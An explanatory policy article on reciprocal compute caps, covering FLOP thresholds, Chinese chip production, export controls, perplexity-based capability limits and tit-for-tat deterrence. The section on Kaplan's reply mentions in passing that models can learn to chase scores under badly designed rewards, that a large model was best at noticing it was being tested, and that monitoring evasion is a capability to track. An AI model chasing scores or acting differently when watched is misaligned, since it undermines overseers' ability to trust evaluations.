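# Reciprocal compute caps as a way to enforce an AI agreement on a rival that makes its own chips

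## What are reciprocal compute caps?

Reciprocal compute caps are agreed limits on how much computing power states may use to train AI models. If one side exceeds the limit, the other is no longer bound by it. The caps would bind a rival, in practice China, as well as the leading states, meaning the United States and its allies, which hold most of the world's AI computing power and control key parts of the chip supply chain. If the rival trained a model above the limit, the leading states could do the same. The hope is that this prospect alone would keep the rival within the limit.

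Reciprocal compute caps address a weakness in the obvious penalty for a breach, which is to stop selling the offender chips. That penalty works only on a state that needs to buy them, and China increasingly makes its own, though fewer and worse ones. No reciprocal compute cap is in force as of December 2026. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that even the proposed US-China dialogue on AI should stay well short of an arms-control-style deal.

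### Training compute

A developer trains an AI model by passing a vast amount of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one multiplication or addition. Training takes more FLOP when the model is larger or there is more data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, an amount of work, from FLOPS, with a capital S, which is the number of operations a chip or cluster of chips can do each second.

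Huawei, the Chinese technology company, runs an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public data on AI computing, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that the site's peak speed is about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced the model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). At half its peak speed, Horinger would need roughly 72 days to do that much arithmetic. A real run would probably take longer, because the site's buildings stand in separate zones and Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently than Nvidia's does.

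Compute matters because more of it has reliably produced better models. Researchers describe this relationship with "scaling laws", fitted curves that show a model's basic error rate falling smoothly as compute, data and model size rise. Developers have acted on these curves, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Most of that growth came from buying more chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute behind notable models had been doubling about every six months, while the computation a dollar buys took two years or more to double.

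Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. That range is very wide, but even at the low end, a cap fixed in FLOP slows progress and does not stop it.

### Why compute and not something else

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for governing AI through its hardware: outsiders can detect large concentrations of chips, a chip's owner can keep others from using it, anyone can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies can make them. The other inputs to AI do badly on most of these tests. Once an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it for free. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip, by contrast, can do only a limited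 amount of work, and others can't use it while one user has it.

Chips are also expensive and use a lot of power. The H100, a leading Nvidia chip, cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A chip of this class draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and leading projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of them. That much equipment is hard to hide, and its cooling is even harder to hide.

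Horinger is a good example because Epoch AI's analysts didn't need access to the site. They followed its construction on satellite images from October 2023, when the land was cleared. They took a finished shell, coloured streaks in the images from spinning cooling-tower fans and, in one case, cars outside as signs that a building had started operating. They estimated 170 megawatts of computing load from the cooling equipment. They then used company disclosures and what they knew of Huawei's chips to estimate the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would have the same total speed on paper.

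A state could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden in this way. Inspectors also cannot tell from a satellite image what a building's chips are computing, so they need records or access from the operator to check whether a training run exceeded a ceiling.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on a few companies, all in the United States or in places friendly to it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly every leading-edge AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

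### What a cap would forbid

A cap on training compute would forbid any training run above an agreed number of FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap on installed chips would limit how much hardware a state could own, and so how fast it could compute, but not its total computation. Governments could use both. Under either cap, people could keep using existing models. Training is easier to police than the use of models because, as Barnett points out, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few.

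The lower the ceiling, the less computing power a state needs to break it. At half its peak speed, Horinger would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours. A state far behind the leaders in computing power could therefore still violate a low ceiling.

### Enforcement by withholding chips

If China bought all its AI chips abroad, the leading states could offer to keep selling them for as long as China kept to the cap. If China broke the cap and the sales stopped, it would still have the chips it had already bought, but these would lose their value for advanced work fairly quickly. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. At the frontier's present pace, a programme relying on old chips would soon fall behind. The leading states could also withhold the machines and memory that China would need to make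 replacements.

The tools for this already exist. Since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it and several allies also control exports of chipmaking equipment and memory. The United States tightened its rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China, and partly loosened them later that year. These rules don't enforce a compute cap, because no cap exists, but they show that governments can administer the kind of export controls that enforcing one would require.

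But a threat to withhold chips has no force against a state already under a complete embargo, because such a state would lose no more chips by breaking an agreement. Withholding chips also gives the target a reason to do without foreign suppliers, and Sastry and colleagues list this "decoupling" among the risks of governing AI through compute. Huawei, for example, developed its Ascend AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain after US controls restricted its access to TSMC. China has also obtained chips through smugglers, who had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

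### Independence is not parity

A rival that makes its own chips has chip independence if no embargo can stop its AI programme, and chip parity if it has as much compute as the leader. It can be independent and still have far less compute than the leader, and China is heading for roughly that position.

Huawei is far from parity with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Ascend is also much weaker, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

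China is closer to independence in AI chips, but Huawei's chips still rely on foreign parts. Epoch AI believes that the Horinger data centre uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. When engineers took a 910C apart, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of such parts and was still using them in 2026. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips estimated for that year, or a third, depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

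So an embargo would still hurt China, and the prospect of foreign chips is still worth a lot to Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, if the United States sold them to China in 2026, would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But an embargo probably could not halt Chinese training. Chinese developers prefer Western chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* acknowledges that they can train on weaker domestic ones at a higher cost. Raising the cost of training is not enough to enforce a ceiling, because developers could still exceed it.

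A reciprocal cap limits the leading states as well as the rival. If the rival makes its own chips, the leading states can no longer threaten to withhold theirs, but they can still threaten to use them. As long as the rival is short of parity, it has reason to worry about what the leading states would do with their larger stock of chips once the cap no longer bound them.

### The chain of claims

Set out in full, the proposal is a chain of five claims.

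1. The cap binds both sides, the leading states as well as the rival.
2. Each side prefers mutual restraint to a race.
3. If one side breaks the cap, the other side notices.
4. The injured side then lifts its own cap and exceeds it to a comparable degree, a response known here as matching.
5. The rival foresees all this and complies.

Each link can fail, and the later sections test them in turn.

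The chain is based on four possible outcomes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes them for a complete pause in AI development, which is the strictest cap, but they are the same for a looser one. The table shows them from one state's point of view, using Gan's illustrative values in arbitrary units.

| | The other side keeps to the cap | The other side breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **This state keeps to the cap** | C, mutual restraint (2.5) | S, restraint while the other side advances (0.6) |
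| **This state breaks the cap** | T, an unanswered breakout (3.2) | R, a race (1.0) |

A breakout is a violation meant to win a decisive lead before the other side responds. Gan assumes that a state values survival at 1 and sole strategic control at 4, and that the two sides share control equally under mutual restraint or in a race. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all of this value is 10% if neither side advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. An unanswered breakout is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2, while mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. A race is worth less than mutual restraint because catastrophe is more likely and advancing lowers the payoff more than pausing does.

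With these values, each state does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5; if the other advances, it yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would each get 2.5 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example of two parties whose separate interests lead to a result they both dislike.

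Matching is meant to change the comparison. A state that expects an answer to its breakout has to plan for R instead of T, and R is 1.0, less than the 2.5 it already has. However, the injured side must answer within the response window, which closes once answering would no longer restore its position. After that, the state that broke out keeps T.

The order of the payoffs, T above C above R above S, is an assumption, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Two of the five claims depend directly on this order. The claim that each side prefers mutual restraint to a race requires C to exceed R, and a government confident of winning the race might well disagree. The claim that the injured side would lift its own cap requires R to exceed S. Barnett expects leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development to be worried enough to enforce an agreement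 too. This is plausible for sanctions but much less obvious for matching, because matching requires leaders to resume the kind of training that worried them.

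## What would be capped, and what counts as matching?

A state can match a violation only if both sides agree on what they are comparing. They could limit the operations in a single training run, the chips a state owns, or the abilities of the finished models. These limits can't easily be converted into one another, because a training run that uses three times the permitted operations doesn't produce a model that is three times as capable as permitted.

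### A fixed ceiling on training runs

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, also sets a lower threshold of 10²² FLOP. Anyone could train freely below the lower threshold. Between the two, a developer would need approval from the coalition that runs the agreement, and the coalition would monitor the run. Nobody could train above 10²⁴ FLOP.

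The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations and about two years to reach the upper one of 10²⁴.

Leading developers already train far above MIRI's ceiling. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train. That is much less than outsiders had assumed, but it could still be up to a hundred times MIRI's ceiling.

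| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Multiple of MIRI's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins | 0.01 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's ceiling | 1 |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model | 4 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released for download | 5 |
| Below 10²⁶ | Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 100 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 500 |

Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Their draft would let the parties change the number later.

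MIRI's cap would bind both the United States and China, but its enforcement does not depend on matching, so it is not fully reciprocal. The main enforcement tools are export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, disrupting the offending project. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could kill everyone. If they are right, responding to one violation with another would only add to the danger.

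### A ceiling that both sides raise

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a different design in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China keep their AI systems under a shared ceiling on capability, raise the ceiling together, and later pause. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Until then, most progress comes from more computing power, while the two governments hold back improvements in algorithms and require researchers to make their ideas public.

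A moving ceiling restricts the leading developers less than MIRI's does, since they can keep building better models, only more slowly. It also allows a mild form of matching. If the rival moved to the next level six months early, the leading states could do the same, which would put both back on a common schedule.

But a common ceiling on capability lets the side that is behind catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries agreed to a ceiling at the American level, the Chinese company could close the same gap without breaking any rule. The leading states would then have no lead in models, though they might still have many more chips. Plan A also doesn't rely on matching to make the two sides comply, because its punishment for cheating is destroying compute.

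### Limits on what a model can do

A ceiling on capability needs a measure of capability. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one that researchers have used for decades. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. The model reads the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over n tokens

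log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would promise not to cross until they reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). 机器之心's article puts OpenAI's best unreleased model at 0.732 in November 2026 and its best public one, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, so a limit at 0.70 would start to bind OpenAI fairly soon. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues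 more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

These proposals are addressed to companies, which could adopt them without a treaty. Governments could use the same measure, and its clear advantage over FLOP is that it reflects better algorithms. If a developer found a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, a perplexity limit would still prohibit the model even though a FLOP cap would allow it.

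Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan praised OpenAI for publishing its numbers and published Anthropic's own, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on perplexity. The most serious is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well.

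OpenAI's models show how much this leaves out. GPT-4o and the later o3 had nearly the same pretraining results, but Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, GPT-4.5 had a better log-perplexity than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a capability score of only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit set in 2023 at slightly better than GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress through late 2025.

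Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their perplexity look worse on purpose. They could change how training ends or add another training objective, and still get an equally useful model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for perplexity, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Kaplan thinks this is riskier, since a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic's audits found less misbehaviour in its larger recent models than in its smaller ones, but Kaplan calls that evidence preliminary, and the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested.

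The AI Futures Project is more favourable to a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) accept most of these problems and add an extreme example of gaming: a model that never outputs the letter "Z" has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They still support the limit as an incomplete rule that developers could improve, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

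AI companies' loss figures can't be compared directly. Anthropic's best internal model has a loss (another name for log-perplexity) of 0.225 and OpenAI's has one of 0.732, but the companies test on different text. As Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic also splits each word into more tokens, which lowers the figure per token. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all companies, though it would need access to each developer's raw model before release. Finding such a party would be harder between rival states. Beijing or Washington might let inspectors count chips, but letting them test a country's best secret model would be a much bigger concession.

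Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and also track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides up its compute. This mix of measurements would describe a developer's progress better than any single number, but it would be a poor trigger for retaliation because two governments could disagree about whether the same measurements showed that anyone had exceeded a limit.

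### Equal ceilings, ratios and growth limits

Whatever the parties measure, they also have to decide how the two sides' limits relate. The simplest option is to set the same limit for both, as New START did for American and Russian warheads. An equal limit is easy to write down for training runs, but it would be drastic for chips because the two sides start so far apart. Capping each side's annual production at Huawei's expected 2026 level would require Nvidia to cut its output by 96%.

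A ratio would keep the leading states ahead. If the agreement allowed them ten chips for every one of China's, they would have to give up some of their advantage but would keep most of it. A ratio also complicates what counts as a matching response. If China installed 100,000 chips too many, the leading states could add 100,000 of their own, or they could add a million to restore the ratio. China would call adding a million a large escalation, while the leading states would call it proportionate, so the parties would have to settle in advance which response the agreement allows.

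Under a limit on growth, the two sides don't have to agree on a starting point, because each starts from what it already has. But equal growth rates widen the absolute gap. If Huawei's and Nvidia's annual outputs both grew by 50% a year for three years, Huawei's would rise from 880,000 to about 3 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia's from 23 million to about 78 million. The ratio would stay at 26 to 1, but the gap would grow from 22 million to 75 million.

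Growth limits would also be very restrictive. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending grew about threefold a year. Even an agreement that let each side's spending double every year would force both companies to slow down. But a spending limit would only loosely limit compute. If a dollar bought twice as much computation every two years, doubling the budget each year would let compute grow about 2.8-fold a year.

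Equal ceilings on training runs seem the most practical of these options. They don't require anyone to scrap chips, and both sides know what a matching run would be. But they leave the difference in chips untouched, and chips are useful for much more than one big training run.

### Whose compute counts

A cap that covered only computing inside the United States would be easy to get around. An American company could rent a data centre in Norway or Japan, train its model there and bring the result home. China would see an American model well above the cap, even though nobody had broken the cap on American soil. Chinese companies could do the same in any country outside the agreement.

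The parties could count compute by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them. Counting by location misses training that a country's developers do abroad, and counting by owner misses the chips they rent. Counting by user comes closest to what the parties care about, but inspectors would need the customer records of every large data centre. A workable agreement would probably count chips against the country that hosts them and training runs against the country where the developer is based.

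Finke, writing in July 2026, assumes that China and all NATO members sign. That would include the United States and most of Europe, including the Netherlands, where the lithography company ASML is based, but not Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, which are close American partners with advanced chip industries. MIRI's draft aims for worldwide membership. Scher and colleagues explain that an agreement between only the US and China would not last, because without global enforcement a third country would probably catch up with their ceiling in a couple of years.

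Chip limits are harder to set when allies are included. If each of NATO's 32 members had the same allowance as China, NATO would be allowed 32 times as many chips, which China would be unlikely to accept. The allies would need one shared allowance and a way to divide it. A violation by one ally would also affect the others. If a French company went over the limit, China could claim the right to match the excess, and the United States would face a larger Chinese programme even if it had kept every promise.

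### How far to go in response

An injured state has more choices than doing nothing and starting a race. The table runs from the smallest response to the largest.

| Response | What the injured side does | What remains of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Single matching run | Trains one model as far above the cap as the violator did, then returns to the cap | All of it |
| Higher cap | Raises its own cap to the violator's level and keeps it there | The same rules at a looser level |
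| Matching with a margin | Goes further than the violator did | The rules, if the violator does not answer in turn |
| Partial release | Drops the limit on training runs but keeps chip limits and inspections | A count of each side's chips |
| Full release | Drops every limit | Nothing |

A small response preserves the agreement but may not deter much. A government that wants larger models and is confident in its own developers might be happy with a higher cap for both sides, so it could use a violation to renegotiate the treaty. Matching the violation with an added margin makes it not worth committing, but the violator may see the margin as a separate violation and respond to that too.

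Full release is the most frightening threat, but it is the least suitable response to most violations. In Gan's illustrative numbers, moving from mutual restraint to a race cuts each side's payoff from 2.5 to 1.0. The injured side would have little reason to accept that loss because its rival exceeded a limit by 10%, and the rival knows this. Partial release looks better for a serious violation. Both sides could train as they liked, but inspectors would stay in the data centres, so neither government would have to guess how fast the other was moving, and they could restore the limit later.

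### A rival trains at three times the cap

Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and inspectors find that China has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴. The leading states decide to respond in proportion. They could match the training run, the chips or the capability that China gained, and these options lead to quite different actions.

**Matching the run.** The leading states train one model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so both sides have used the same amount of compute, which inspectors can check. But this could produce a more capable model than the violation did. If the leading states' algorithms are one year ahead, then even at the low end of Barnett's range, a 3-fold gain each year, a Chinese developer would need 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match their model.

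A run of this size would take one H100 about 35,000 days at half its peak speed. China could have used 1,160 H100-equivalents for a month, or 11,600 for three days. If it used a secret cluster of 1,160, it could repeat the run every month, even after the leading states did a single matching run. They could restore the balance in hardware by adding 1,160 chips of their own. That addition would be almost too small to notice, at about one twenty-thousandth of Nvidia's output for 2026.

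**Matching the capability.** Estimates of a year's progress in algorithms range from the equivalent of 3 times the compute to 60 times, so training with three times the compute is equivalent to between about three months and a year of that progress. If a rival trains a model at three times the cap, leading states that are a year ahead in algorithms can build an equally good model within the cap and may not need to respond at all. China would be in a much worse position if the United States cheated. Even at the low estimate, a Chinese developer a year behind would need nine times the cap to match an American run at three times the cap, and Washington might describe that as a new and larger violation.

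Both governments care most about capability, but it is the hardest of the three to measure, and the violator is unlikely to hand over its model for testing. Runs and chips are cruder measures, but they can be counted. An agreement should probably match runs with runs and hidden chips with chips, and specify, before anyone cheats, how large a response each violation allows. Otherwise the parties will have to negotiate what "comparable" means during a crisis, while the response window closes.

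### Gains that break no rule

A state could also get ahead without exceeding the cap, a possibility the discussion so far leaves out, by finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as MIRI's ceiling allows. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls 3-fold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 under the ceiling in less than six years. If it falls 60-fold a year, this would take about a year and a half. These figures assume that improvements found on large runs also work on small ones, which is not always true, and that research continues at its present pace.

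Kaplan believes that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. In 机器之心's account of the post, Kaplan adds that even a developer that did nothing to slow its research might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on one run. Compute would still matter a lot, but developers would use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A limit on installed chips would cover these uses, much of which a ceiling on the size of each run would miss. Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar argument in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, preferring compute caps to perplexity limits because research has to slow down as well as training.

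Anthropic's disclosure alarmed some supporters of compute agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) argued that it undermines Plan A, which lets researchers publish their algorithms on the assumption that every cluster big enough to exploit them is monitored. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only most of Anthropic's models, and that the largest may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The worry is still reasonable, because about 13,000 H100-equivalents could do 10²⁶ operations in three months at half their peak speed, and that is only a sixth of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would still rule out such a cluster if inspectors could find it.

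States can also get more out of a model after training it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and they do better with more compute. On AIME, a mathematics contest that developers use as a test, 100 times more compute per question has typically raised scores from about 20% to about 80%. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned in January 2025 that governments were writing AI laws around the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to this method. A training cap would also miss these gains. If two states held identical models within the cap, the one with more chips would get better answers or run more copies.

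The parties could offset better algorithms by lowering the ceiling every year. To hold ability constant, MIRI's limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year at the low estimate of algorithmic progress. At the high estimate, it would have to fall below 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is close to the threshold where monitoring starts. Negotiators could not write a schedule from a range that wide, so the parties would still have to keep measuring capability.

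Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, so this is likely to be the weakest part of their verification. Plan A would instead make ideas public so that discoveries give neither side a lead, although they would make both sides' models more capable under the same cap.

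If research continues in private under a ceiling on capability, each side builds up improvements that it isn't allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and warn that if a company broke the limit, its capabilities could grow very quickly back towards where they would otherwise have been. Under reciprocal caps, an overhang helps deterrence because a state with unused discoveries could match a rival's violation sooner. But a state planning a breakout could also move faster, and at a time of its choosing.

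If China finds a better algorithm and trains within the cap, it has not violated the agreement. The leading states may be losing their advantage, but exceeding their own cap in response would be a violation. They can instead ask for new terms or leave.

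## When does the threat of retaliation keep both sides in?

Matching a breach takes time, so a government tempted to break a cap has to weigh a gain now against a loss later. If the two sides faced this choice only once, in a prisoner's dilemma both would break the cap, because neither would face a later loss. But the United States and China would face the choice again every month for as long as the agreement lasted. Game theorists call this a repeated game, and they have worked out fairly exactly when the prospect of future rounds is enough to make both players cooperate.

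### Axelrod's tournaments

Much of the optimism about retaliation goes back to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He asked game theorists for programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, choosing whether to cooperate or defect at each move based on the moves so far. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported the first tournament, in which fourteen programs played games of 200 moves against one another and against a program that moved at random. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won with the highest total score. Submitted by the mathematician and psychologist Anatol Rapoport, it cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move.

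Axelrod then published the results and invited new entries. He received 62 from people who knew what had won and could design against it. Tit-for-tat won again, according to *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) lists the qualities that people came to credit for its success: it never defects first, it retaliates against every defection, it returns to cooperating when the other player does, and opponents can easily predict it.

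Under a compute cap, a government playing tit-for-tat would stay within its limit until the rival exceeded its own, match the violation for as long as it lasted, and then comply again.

The tournaments are weaker evidence for such a policy than their fame suggests. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than that opponent does. It won on total points by doing fairly well with many different partners, whereas the United States and China each have one main rival in AI and care a good deal about who is ahead. The result also depended on who entered. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reran the surviving programs from the second round and found the same winner, but also found that the original field was especially favourable to it. Tit-for-tat did not win a far larger tournament that included every strategy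 available to the researchers. The best of Axelrod's second-round entries came sixteenth, and almost all of the strategies above it had been trained by reinforcement learning.

Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane applied the argument to states in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). They expected cooperation to be easier when there were few players, their interests overlapped and they cared about the future. Concern about the future would restrain states more if they had long time horizons, stakes of a similar size from one round to the next, reliable information about what others were doing, and quick news of any change. An agreement between two AI powers has the advantage of few players, but its stakes are uneven, because a violation in a year when models are close to some decisive ability could be worth more than all the earlier opportunities to cheat combined.

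### How patient a state must be

The simplest threat to analyse is permanent retaliation: if one side ever breaks the cap, both race from then on. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger". Let δ be the discount factor, the value a state puts on next month's payoff compared with the same payoff this month. A state that keeps to the cap for ever gets

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

A state that breaks the cap gets the breakout payoff T for one month and the race payoff R in every month after that:

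T + δR + δ²R + … = T + δR / (1 − δ).

Keeping to the cap is at least as good if C / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δR / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The top of the fraction is what a state gains in a month by cheating. The bottom is what it loses when an unanswered breakout turns into a race. Gan's illustrative payoffs were T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, so the threshold is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 0.32. A state would therefore comply even if it valued next month only a third as much as this month. Gan meant these payoffs for a single round that settles the contest, so using them as monthly payoffs only illustrates the arithmetic.

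That assumes an answer after one month. If the violation goes unanswered for k months, the cheat collects T in each of them before the race begins. The value of cheating, expressed as a monthly average, is then (1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏR, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) derives the same condition in continuous time, with a "detection lag" in place of k. The table shows how the threshold rises with the delay. The last column gives each monthly threshold as the value a state must put on a payoff one year away.

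| Months before the answer | Lowest monthly discount factor | Same threshold per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | Close to 0 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 24 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 36 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

A monthly discount factor of 0.95 means caring only a little more than half as much about next year as about this year, and most governments probably care more than that. A government that discounted the future by 5% a year would still comply even if its violation could go unanswered for 22 years.

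That last figure is not credible. The formula gives it only because it assumes that retaliation, however late, turns the breakout into an ordinary race and takes away the violator's lead. If a breakout settled the contest before the other side retaliated, this assumption would fail, and the threat of retaliation would not deter the breakout at any level of patience.

The discount factor must also account for the chance that the agreement ends for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government or a war. Suppose a state discounts the future by 5% a year and sees a 30% chance each year that the agreement will collapse for such a reason. Its yearly discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, and the threat of retaliation would deter it only if the retaliation came within 34 months.

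The payoffs matter at least as much. If an unanswered breakout were worth 6 a month instead of 3.2, the threshold would be 3.5 / 5, or 0.7. The same state would then cheat if it expected to go unanswered for a year. So if a government thinks AI will soon decide the balance of power, it must be able to retaliate much faster, or its rival must be much more patient, for the threat to work.

### Why tit-for-tat is weaker than it looks

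Permanent retaliation is a very blunt threat. Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, since a violator that goes back to the cap suffers only one month of retaliation. The violator gets T in the month of the violation and S in the next month, when it complies and the other side exceeds the cap. After that both comply again. A single lapse does not pay if

C + δC ≥ T + δS, or δ ≥ (T − C) / (C − S).

With the same payoffs this is 0.7 / 1.9, or about 0.37, only slightly more than permanent retaliation requires.

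If both governments play tit-for-tat, the injured side's retaliation can start a cycle of violations. Suppose China exceeds the cap in March and returns to it in April. The United States exceeds the cap in April to match the March violation, and China copies it in May. The United States, having seen China comply in April, complies in May and then retaliates in June. The two sides take turns breaking the cap, and each averages a payoff of (3.2 + 0.6) / 2, or 1.9 a month. If the United States lets the March violation go, both return to 2.5.

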